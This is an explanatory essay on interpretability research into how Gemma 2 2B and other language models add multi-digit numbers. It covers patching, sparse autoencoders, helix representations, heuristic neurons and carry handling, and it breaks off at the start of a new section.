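# How Gemma 2 2B adds numbers

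## The question about Gemma 2 2B and what would answer it

Gemma 2 2B is a small language model that Google DeepMind released in 2024, with weights that anyone can download. It produces text by predicting one short unit at a time. It learned to add whole numbers during training, without anyone programming a method of addition into it. Whatever method it uses is encoded in the values of about two billion parameters. Finding that method is a problem for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts that people can understand.

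*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of tools for reading the internal activity of the Gemma 2 models. It closes with a list of open problems, written by the Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda, that the tools might help solve. The first question under "Scalable circuit analysis" is what "the learned algorithm for addition" is in Gemma 2 2B. A circuit is the subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that carries out a given task. Nanda had asked a similar question about larger models in general in *Circuits in the wild*, part of an earlier collection of his problems: "How does addition work? (Focus on 2-digit)". The newer question is about one specific model, so somebody could finish answering it.

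The entry is a single line and gives no reason for choosing addition, but addition has two advantages. A researcher can generate as many sums as an experiment needs and know the right answer to each, which isn't possible for most questions on the list, such as what happens when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Researchers can also compare the model's method with ones people already understand, such as the schoolbook procedure, the adder circuits in computer chips, or memorisation, although a table of all sums of two three-digit numbers would need 810,000 entries. Each method produces different intermediate quantities, which researchers can look for inside the model. The model may, however, add in a way that no one would teach.

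### A model that writes from the left

Language models read and write tokens, units of text that are often whole words. Many models have a single token for a number such as 147, but Gemma 2 2B's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, according to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024). The model therefore receives the prompt "147+255=" as eight tokens.

At each token position the model keeps a running vector of 2,304 numbers, the residual stream. The vector passes through 26 layers, and each layer adds to it twice. First come the attention heads, eight to a layer, which copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. Then comes an MLP layer, made of many units called neurons, which transforms the vector at one position without access to any other. In symbols, leaving out the rescaling that Gemma 2 applies before and after each step:

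$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x;\ \text{earlier positions}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

So only attention can bring the digits of the two operands together, and an MLP layer can work only on information already at its position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model runs again to produce the next one. The model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, mostly English, to match the next-token probabilities of a larger model, so its arithmetic is in that sense an imitation of the larger model's predictions about text.

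Addition is difficult for Gemma 2 2B because it writes the answer from left to right, while carries move from right to left. A person who works out 147 + 255 = 402 on paper starts with the units: 7 + 5 is 12, write 2 and carry 1; 4 + 5 + 1 is 10, write 0 and carry 1; 1 + 2 + 1 is 4. Gemma 2 2B has to write the 4 first. The hundreds digits add up to only 3, and the tens digits add up to 9, so the first digit is 4 only because of the carry from the units. If the second number were 252, the answer would be 399, and if it were 253, the answer would be 400. Changing the last digit of an operand by one can therefore change the first digit of the answer, so at the equals sign the model must use all six digits or risk getting the first digit wrong.

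### Swapping activations between two sums

To find out which components matter for a task, researchers mostly use activation patching. They replace a component's output with its output on another prompt and see whether the answer changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure with prompts about landmarks, but a pair of sums would also work. Researchers could run the model on "147+255=", whose answer begins with 4, and save the output of every component. They would then run it on "147+252=", whose answer begins with 3, but overwrite the output of a single MLP layer at the equals sign with the saved one. If the model now gives more probability to 4 and less to 3, the saved output contains information that the first digit depends on. Repeating the swap for every layer and every position shows where the information travels.

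Since the two prompts differ in only one digit, the map shows only how the model handles that digit. Components that recognise the task as addition behave alike in both runs, so finding them would require changing the plus sign to a minus. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result concerns the difference between the chosen prompts and does not extend to prompts outside the set. The choice of pairs therefore largely determines what the experiment can show. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), for example, pairs 347 + 231, which has no carry, with 347 + 415, in which the units produce one.

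The result of a swap can also depend on its direction. Copying activations from the run that shows the behaviour into the run that lacks it tests whether they are sufficient to restore it, while copying the other way tests whether they are necessary to maintain it. For example, the first digit of 402 is a 4 because the tens column sums to 9 and the units column overflows. Suppose a separate component signals each fact, and the contrasting prompt is 147 + 232 = 379, where neither holds. Copying either signal alone into the 379 run leaves the first digit at 3, so both components look irrelevant. But removing either one from the 402 run turns the 4 into a 3, so both look essential. If instead either of two components is enough by itself, the removal test misses them. Real models do contain such backups, which partly compensate when a researcher disables the original.

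### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Patching locates information without showing what form it takes. The 2,304 entries of a residual stream vector seldom mean anything one by one, and single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a trained tool that rewrites such a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It has an encoder, which decides how strongly each direction is present in the vector $x$, and a decoder, which adds the directions up again:

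$$f(x) = \text{JumpReLU}_\theta(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|f(x)\|_0$, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of directions used. With a larger $\lambda$, the reconstruction uses fewer directions but is less accurate.

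JumpReLU leaves a score unchanged if it exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and otherwise sets it to zero. The SAE learns a separate threshold for each direction. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains why this helps. Suppose a feature scores about 5 when it is present, and noise gives it scores of up to 1 when it is absent. The older ReLU function sets only negative scores to zero, so it keeps the noise. Subtracting 1 from every score before applying ReLU removes the noise but also reduces the 5 to a 4. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 removes the noise and keeps the 5 unchanged.

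Gemma Scope provides SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. Their dictionaries contain about 16,000 or 65,000 directions, though a few for the residual stream have up to a million. The hope is to find a direction that is active exactly when, for example, the units column produces a carry.

SAEs on either side of an MLP layer still leave the step between them obscure, because a typical SAE direction draws on a great many neurons at once. That is awkward for a question about an algorithm, when the adding may well happen in that very step. A transcoder is a sparse, more readable substitute that a researcher trains to reproduce what an MLP layer does to its input. It has the same two-part form as an SAE, but it takes in the layer's input and aims at the layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable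 LLM Feature Circuits*, showed what this buys. At a given token position, the direct contribution of feature $i$ in one layer to feature $j$ in a later layer is

$$f_i(x)\,\left(d_i \cdot e_j\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ writes and $e_j$ the direction that feature $j$ reads. The first factor depends on the prompt. The second is a fixed number, which one can calculate from the transcoders without running the model. If one feature stood for "units digit 7" and another for "units column overflows", the strength of the link between them would be the same for every sum, and nobody would have to establish it sum by sum. Links that run through attention heads also depend on how strongly the head attends, which again varies with the prompt.

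Gemma Scope includes one suite of transcoders, for the MLP layers of Gemma 2 2B. Lieberum and colleagues found that, at equal sparsity, replacing the MLP layers with these transcoders harms the model's predictions more than splicing in the SAEs for the MLP outputs. Dunefsky and colleagues had found the opposite in the older model GPT-2 Small. The Gemma Scope paper leaves the cause open, including the possibility of an error in one of the implementations. The transcoders also leave many active features to interpret. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists the Gemma Scope transcoders it used: in the first eleven layers they have about 16,000 features each, with an average of 70 to 115 active on a token. At that rate, the eight tokens of "147+255=" activate nearly 20,000 features over the 26 layers, and most of them would have to be removed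 before the rest could be read as an algorithm. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several subsequent layers, are a later alternative, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used a set for Gemma 2 2B.

Researchers have grown more skeptical of these tools since 2024. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope, announced that they were deprioritizing fundamental research on SAEs. They judged current SAEs to be far from capturing a canonical set of the concepts in a model, and doubted that such a set exists. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs on synthetic data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variance. Google DeepMind has still kept supplying the tools, and its *Gemma Scope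 2* (2025) offers SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the newer Gemma 3 models. In addition problems, a feature that looks like "units column overflows" is therefore a hypothesis to test by patching. Nanda's list also includes the question of how SAEs could efficiently capture circular features, which are quantities that a model stores as positions on a circle. Numbers are an obvious candidate.

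### The study that the question cites

The entry on addition refers to one earlier work. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, had applied patching to four models: GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B, and Goat, a version of LLaMA with extra training on arithmetic. They asked questions such as "How much is $n_1$ plus $n_2$?" for all four basic operations. In each experiment they saved the output of an attention block or MLP layer on one question, with answer $r$, and inserted it while the model worked on another, with answer $r'$. They scored the effect of a component $z$ as

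$$\text{IE}(z) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r')}{P^*(r')}\right) - 1$$

where $P$ is the model's probability for an answer before the swap and $P^*$ the probability after it. The score is high when the swap pushes the model from its own answer towards the answer to the other question.

In GPT-J three kinds of site stood out: the first MLP layer at the operands, the attention blocks of layers 11–18 at the last token, and the MLP layers around layer 20, also at the last token. This suggested that attention carries the operands to the end of the prompt and that MLP layers there work out the result. To check, Stolfo and colleagues picked pairs of questions with different operands and the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A component that carries the operands should still have an effect in such a pair, while one that carries the result should lose it. The attention blocks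 kept theirs. The late MLP layers at the last token lost nearly all of theirs, as their share of the total effect of all MLP layers shows:

| Model | Answers tested | Share when the answers differ | Share when the answers are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | up to 300 | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | up to 300 | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B | one digit | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat | one digit | 33.5% | 7.4% |

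The pattern also seems specific to calculation. The share was 8.7% when GPT-J only had to repeat a number from the prompt, and 4.2% when it answered factual questions.

This is good evidence about where these models calculate, but it bears less on Gemma 2 2B than the citation might suggest. GPT-J and Pythia have single tokens for the numbers in the experiment, so they produce the whole answer in one step. LLaMA and Goat split numbers into digits, as Gemma does, so Stolfo and colleagues tested them only on problems with one-digit answers, and sums below ten involve no carry. None of these models therefore had to write a leading digit that depends on a carry from later digits, as Gemma must for 147 + 255. Stolfo and colleagues also did not test attention heads separately or try to identify what operation the late MLP layers perform.

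### What a full answer must contain

An answer has to describe the algorithm Gemma 2 2B uses to add numbers, not just where in the model it runs, and this requires four things. The first is how the model represents numbers, including what in the residual stream distinguishes 147 from 148 and whether the model stores a number digit by digit, as a single quantity or in both ways. The second is which components transform those representations and what each one does. This part should cover which heads bring which digits to the equals sign and how the MLP layers compute a digit from them, in enough detail that somebody could write the procedure as a program.

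Both accounts need causal tests, because a researcher may be able to decode a pattern from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. If the account of the representation is right, changing the stored 7 in 147 to an 8 should raise the answer by one. If the account of the components is right, disabling those components should ruin addition but leave other abilities mostly intact.

The last requirement is that an account of Gemma 2 2B's algorithm should predict which sums the model will get wrong and what it will write instead. Correct answers are weak evidence for any particular algorithm because every sound method of addition gives the same ones, but faulty methods fail on different sums. A model that looked only one column to the right before writing each digit would get 182 + 255 = 437 right but would answer 147 + 255 with 302 instead of 402. A model that relied on memorised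 sums would fail on rare ones, with or without a carry.

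## How models represent two numbers and combine them

Researchers have published three detailed accounts of how language models add numbers, all based on models other than Gemma 2 2B. They describe the geometry of numbers inside a model, the behaviour of single neurons, and the links between sparse features. The models studied all write a number such as 95 as a single token, so they produce the whole answer to 36 + 59 in one step.

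### Numbers as positions on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively. In GPT-J's residual stream after the first layer, the activations change roughly in proportion to the number along one direction, at least up to 99. They also rise and fall along other directions, in cycles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. The cycle of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and the cycle of 10 follows the last digit.

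Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the line and the cycles in one formula, which they call a helix:

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,B(a)^{T}, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]$$

$B(a)$ holds nine numbers: $a$ itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The value $a$ gives a position on a line, and each cosine-sine pair gives a position on a circle, like a clock hand that goes round once every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. The matrix $C$, fitted by regression, maps the line and the circles into the residual stream.

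A model that stores numbers this way can add them by adding angles. Earlier work had found this method, the Clock algorithm, in tiny transformers trained on modular addition. For 36 + 59 it gives:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | last digit 5 |
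| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 (or 195) |

The line can distinguish an answer of 95 from 195. In principle the period-100 circle gives the last two digits, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. Neighbours are 36° apart on the period-10 circle and on opposite sides of the period-2 circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles because they protect against such errors. When they added numbers along the best-fitting straight line in GPT-J's activations, fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 were correct, although the line fitted almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.997$). GPT-J itself gets more than 80% of them right.

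The Clock also needs no separate step for the carry. A number's angle on the period-100 circle represents both of its digits, so adding the angles for 36 and 59 gives the angle for 95, which already includes the carry from 6 + 9.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model a sum with a different first number and replaced the activation at that number with the fitted helix for $a$. They measured how much this raised the logit of $a+b$, the score that the model converts into a probability. At the best layer, the helix raised the logit by 7.21, while the real activation for $a$ raised it by 8.34. For comparison, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Nine PCA directions raised the logit by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. The helix also beat PCA on numbers left out of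 the fit, and a helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no effect. PCA did better on integer division and on multiplication by 1.5, so GPT-J probably stores more about a number than its helix.

They then traced the addition through GPT-J's components. Twenty of its 448 attention heads account for 83.9% of the effect of all heads at the last token. Eleven of the twenty, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the helices of the two operands to that token. The outputs of MLP layers 14–18 look more and more like helix($a+b$), and MLP layers 19–27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers. About 1% of the neurons are enough for GPT-J to answer 80% of the prompts correctly. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of these neurons with values from a formula built from linear terms and cosines of $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance with the real values.

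### The step from two helices to one

Kantamneni and Tegmark say openly that they did not find out how MLP layers 14–18 make one helix out of two. Simply adding the two vectors would not do it, because that gives $\cos\alpha + \cos\beta$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the two angles, and the Clock needs the cosine of their sum:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

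The right-hand side multiplies functions of one operand by functions of the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use this identity but could not isolate the calculation. They also found weaker evidence for helix($a+b$) in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and thought its different type of MLP layer might be the reason.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, have since found a good part of the missing step in Llama 3.1 8B. Its MLP layers are gated, which means that each neuron multiplies two quantities. Neuron $i$ adds the following to the residual stream:

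$$\text{SiLU}(g_i\cdot h)\,(u_i\cdot h)\,d_i$$

Here $h$ is the incoming vector, $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the two directions that the neuron responds to, $d_i$ is the direction it writes, and SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. Feucht and colleagues located the addition in the MLP of layer 18 and found 28 neurons there, about 0.2% of the layer, that write into the part of the residual stream that controls the sum. Setting these to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero lowered it to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to the circle with its own period, and the contributions of its neurons add up to a vector that points at the angle of the sum.

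The same neurons work on questions such as which month comes six months after August. Llama first calculates 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of its activation into an unrelated sum, Llama answered 14, or sometimes 114. On calendar and clock questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons receive one operand through $g_i$ and the other through $u_i$, as the trigonometric identity would require. On plain sums, all 28 respond to both operands through both $g_i$ and $u_i$. Feucht and colleagues think the operands may already be partly mixed before they reach these neurons. For 36 + 59, they have identified the neurons that write the sum onto the circles but have not found the clean multiplication in the identity.

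### A bag of heuristics

A few months before the helix paper, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models have no single procedure for arithmetic, only a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules whose effects add up. This sounds incompatible with the helix paper's conclusion. Both papers analysed GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and Nikankin and colleagues also analysed Llama 3 8B and 70B. They used activation patching to rank the neurons in the middle and late MLP layers at the last token, and found that about 200 per layer were enough to produce correct answers.

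They then plotted the activation of each neuron for every pair of operands. Most of the neurons respond when an operand or the result lies in a certain range, leaves a certain remainder after division, or has a certain pattern of digits. For example, one neuron in layer 24 of Llama 3 8B is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. For 36 + 59, one neuron might respond to results in the nineties, another to results divisible by 5, and another to the sum of an even and an odd number. No single neuron determines the answer, but 95 is the only number whose score all three would raise. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule of this kind.

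Nikankin and colleagues tested the rules by silencing neurons. When they silenced every neuron belonging to one rule, accuracy on the problems covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. They then used only the operands and the correct answer to predict which neurons should matter for a given problem. Silencing those neurons reduced accuracy far more than silencing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, silencing 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

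These tests show that the neurons matter and that their labels are informative, but not that the rules are separate from one another, because the neurons of a Clock would also pass. In a Clock, a neuron tuned to one point on the period-5 circle responds to results with a particular remainder after division by 5, and removing it would make the model do worse on exactly those results.

### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

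The third account comes from Anthropic. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution graphs, which show how sparse features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt. They train a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for the model's MLP layers. On the chosen prompt, they then hold the attention patterns fixed and add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP layers' output. This makes the input to each feature a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, which the graph shows as arrows. Pruning removes about nine tenths of the features and other nodes, and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about a fifth.

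An attribution graph shows what the attention heads copied but not why they attended where they did. It also describes a substitute for the model, so researchers have to confirm each finding by changing features in the model itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

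On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, shows separate paths for the rough size of the sum and for its last digit. On the rough path, features for the approximate size of each operand activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates one for "the sum is near 92". On the exact path, "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that combination, which activates "the sum ends in 5". The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Because numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart, the rough path only has to be right to within about 5, and the model can do without a separate carry. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1.

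Ameisen and colleagues call the features for combinations such as "6 plus 9" lookup-table features, because they resemble entries in a memorised table of one-digit sums. A short argument shows why a transcoder needs them. A feature is active when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Suppose that a feature for "the sum is 5" took its input directly from the operands, and let $s(x,y)$ be its score for $x+y$ before the threshold. Each operand contributes to the score separately, so

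$$s(1,4)+s(2,3) = s(1,3)+s(2,4)$$

If both scores on the left pass the threshold, at least one on the right must pass it too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The transcoder therefore has to detect particular combinations before it can represent their sum. A gated neuron does not have this limit, because it multiplies two inputs. In a model with gated layers, lookup-table features could therefore come partly from the transcoder rather than the model.

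To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of selected features in Claude. Reversing "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, which keeps the tens digit and has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but it gave 91, and they warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The tests gave clearer evidence that the paths are separate. Interfering with the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path, and interfering with the last-digit features left the rough-size path mostly intact.

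Lindsey and colleagues found that the "6 plus 9" feature is also active on prompts that aren't explicitly about arithmetic. For example, it is active when Claude predicts the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which can be calculated from the journal's founding around 1960. When they replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

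### Do the accounts conflict?

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier research into two opposing camps, one proposing algorithms such as the Clock and the other a bag of heuristics. But both descriptions are meant to fit the same neurons in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and to a large extent they can. A rule about remainders corresponds to a position on one of the small circles, and a rule about ranges to a stretch of the period-100 circle or the line. For example, two of the 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B together distinguish odd sums from even ones, so they can be described equally well as a pair of heuristics or as the period-2 circle. When Feucht and colleagues silenced both, the model gave more probability to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity. *Modular Arithmetic* suggests that rules about remainders can also be restated in terms of digits, since a neuron for a certain remainder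 after division by 5 is really following the units digit.

The papers also disagree partly because they describe different stages of the calculation. Nikankin and colleagues could extract the answer from Llama 3 8B's activations with a simple classifier from layer 16 onwards, and most of the neurons they identified are in later layers. A neuron in layer 24 that responds to results between 150 and 180 may help turn an existing sum into an output token. It would then be doing the same job that Kantamneni and Tegmark assign to GPT-J's MLP layers 19–27, and would be weak evidence of how the model adds.

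GPT-J's mistakes fit all three accounts. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. These answers have the right last digit but the wrong size, as expected if a model works out the two separately. Forgotten carries would also produce answers that are 10 too low, but those errors should be concentrated on sums whose last digits add up to 10 or more, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found no such concentration. They trace the errors to the final scores, which rise and fall with a period of 10, so 85 and 105 also score well when the answer is 95.

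The Clock does not fully match what these models do. In Claude, Ameisen and colleagues found important features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, and circles describe these features badly. In GPT-J, the formula for the neurons recovers only about three quarters of their performance. The Clock is therefore a good summary of most of what these neurons do, but the rest can so far be described only by a list of further rules.

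Work on Llama 3 gives more reason to see the neurons as a single mechanism. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, presented the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a core of neurons that matter in all three formats, whereas a loose collection of rules picked up from different kinds of text should use different neurons for each. They then took sums that Llama 3 8B solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this repaired more than 97% of the addition failures. Because the successful run already contained the right answer, the repair shows that the same neurons carry the answer in every format, but not how they compute it. However, only 53.9% of the shared addition neurons fell under exactly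 the same kinds of rule in all three formats, which suggests that a neuron's "heuristic" depends partly on the prompts researchers use to classify it.

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) studies how Llama 3 8B represents the finished sum. From layer 17 onwards, the activation at the last token alone determines the answer to a three-digit sum. Yan could change single digits of the answer by editing this activation. For example, removing the direction for a tens digit of 2 and adding the one for 5 changed 423 to 453. But these directions depend on the next higher digit, so the model doesn't store the digits independently. A direction learned from sums in the four hundreds fails on sums in the seven hundreds unless Yan first rotates it by a suitable amount. Circles could be part of the reason, since on the period-100 circle the step from 23 to 26 points in a different direction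 from the step from 73 to 76.

### Numbers without a token of their own

Kantamneni and Tegmark warn that their account cannot apply unchanged to Gemma 2 9B, a larger version of Gemma 2 2B, which splits numbers into digits and must use additional algorithms to combine the digits. Nikankin and colleagues likewise say that analyzing models with single-digit tokens might lead to different conclusions.

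Results from Gemma 4 12B, a newer model that also writes numbers digit by digit, suggest that the difference is large. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) found 22 directions in the model's residual stream that control the answers to sums up to 99. The 11 directions closest to the circles recovered only 23% of the effect of the full set, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. The paper measured this in layer 43 of 48, just before the model writes its answer, so the circles may matter more in earlier layers.

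Circles for single digits would also lose the carry. On the period-10 circle, 6 and 9 add up to 540°, or one full turn plus 180°. The 180° gives the digit 5, but the full turn, which represents the carry, doesn't change the position on the circle.

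## How models that write one digit at a time handle the carry

A model that handles each decimal place separately also needs a way to pass a carry from one place to the next. Most research on this concerns models other than Gemma 2 2B, but some of it covers related models that also write one digit at a time: the first-generation Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B.

### Separate circuits for each decimal place

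According to *Modular Arithmetic*, language models have separate groups of MLP neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer. The main experiments use Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B. These models have a single token for every number of up to three digits, so the input doesn't force them to work digit by digit.

To find the neurons, the researchers ran each model on 1,000 additions without carries and grouped the prompts by the pair of digits in one decimal place. For the units, 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all belong to the class "7 + 1". They then calculated a Fisher score for each neuron, which compares how much its activation differs between classes with how much it varies within them:

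$$F = \frac{\sum_c n_c\,(\mu_c-\mu)^2}{\sum_c n_c\,\sigma_c^2}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of prompts in class $c$, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation on those prompts, and $\mu$ is its overall mean. A neuron with a high score responds to the digits in that place and largely ignores the others. All neurons that score above a chosen threshold form the circuit for that place. In the relevant layers of Llama 3 8B, these circuits include about 60% of all MLP neurons, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons per layer to get correct answers.

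The researchers then swapped the activations of one circuit between two sums. For example, Llama 3 8B normally answers 347 + 231 with 578. With the units circuit's activations from 261 + 512 = 773, it answers 573, which combines the old hundreds and tens digits with the new units digit. The table shows how many percentage points of probability the intended mixture gained on average over 200 pairs of sums, and how often it became the model's answer:

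| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +30.9 (51%) | +22.8 (33%) | +45.6 (68.5%) |
| Llama 3 70B | +23.2 (24%) | +17.7 (15%) | +29.7 (33.5%) |
| OLMo 2 7B | +27.8 (44%) | +42.6 (54%) | +37.4 (51.5%) |

In every case the intended mixture gained more than any other mixture of the two answers, so the circuits control their own digits. But the separation between them is far from complete. Swapping the units circuit in Llama 3 8B lowered the original answer by 78.9 points and raised the intended one by only 30.9. Other mixtures gained about 18 points, and the remaining 30 went to answers that don't combine the digits of the two sums.

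None of these sums has a carry. In another test on Llama 3 8B, the researchers took the units circuit's activations from a sum that does have one, 347 + 415 = 762, and inserted them into 347 + 231 = 578. If the units circuit also passed on the carry, the answer should have become 582. Instead, 572, which has the new units digit but the old tens digit, gained the most probability. Inserting the tens circuit's activations from 347 + 482 = 829 likewise favoured 528 over 628. The researchers concluded that a separate mechanism probably handles carries. However, they had selected the circuits' neurons using sums without carries. A neuron that responds only to a carry wouldn't change its activation on those sums, so their method couldn't have included it in any circuit.

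The same problem affects their results for Gemma 2 9B, the closest relative of Gemma 2 2B in the study. At the equals sign, this model writes only the hundreds digit, and information about the operands arrives there around layer 28. From that layer on, the hundreds circuit takes up 70–90% of the MLP neurons. The tens circuit is large in layers 28–31 and then shrinks drastically, and no neuron passes the threshold for the units. The researchers suggest that the tens circuit may check for a carry. Gemma 2 9B may still use the units when it writes the first digit, because the carry-free sums could not have revealed a neuron that responds only when the units overflow.

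### Looking one digit ahead

The idea that language models estimate the carry into a digit from only the column immediately to its right comes from *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. The paper tested the idea mainly on Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, which both write numbers digit by digit.

Let $t$ be the column sum of the next column to the right. When a model adds two numbers, the carry into that column is either 0 or 1, so the carry out of it must be one of two values:

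$$\hat{c} \in \left\{\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor \frac{t+1}{10} \right\rfloor\right\}$$

If the two values are the same, the carry is certain; otherwise, the rule picks one of them at random. For 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so they produce a carry whether or not the units do. The first digit is therefore 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which matches the correct answer, 440. For 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the units do, and the rule gives 3 or 4 with equal probability. When adding two numbers, 9 is the only column sum that leaves the carry undecided.

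The idea came from a probing experiment in which Baeumel and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read each digit of the answer from the models' activations just before the models wrote the hundreds digit. The classifiers read the hundreds digit well and the tens digit less well, but got the units digit right less than 24% of the time in every layer. The researchers took this as evidence that the models ignore the units at that point.

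But to write the first digit, a model only needs to compute whether the units add up to 10 or more, not the units digit of the answer. If they do, the most likely units digit is 0, because nine of the 45 pairs that overflow add up to 10. If they don't, it is 9, because ten of the other 55 pairs add up to 9. A classifier given only the carry could therefore predict the units digit correctly about 19% of the time. A score below 24% is consistent with a model that discards most of the information in the units column but keeps the carry.

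The next test was more direct. Baeumel and colleagues wrote five sets of 100 sums, which cover the different ways a carry can affect the first digit, and measured how often each model got that digit right:

| Type of sum | Example | Tens sum | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | below 9 | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | below 9 | 99% | 100% |
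| Carry from the units reaches the hundreds | 246 + 155 = 401 | 9 | 81% | 77% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | above 9 | 99% | 100% |
| No carry, but the tens add up to 9 | 256 + 142 = 398 | 9 | 86% | 71% |

Both models make nearly all their mistakes where the rule leaves the carry undecided. Llama 3 8B, which writes three digits per token, got at least 99% right in all five sets, but it had the same difficulty with six-digit numbers, where it must write the first three digits before the last three. Its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply on sums such as 111,382 + 111,634, in which a carry from the tens passes through the hundreds.

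### Some information does come from further right

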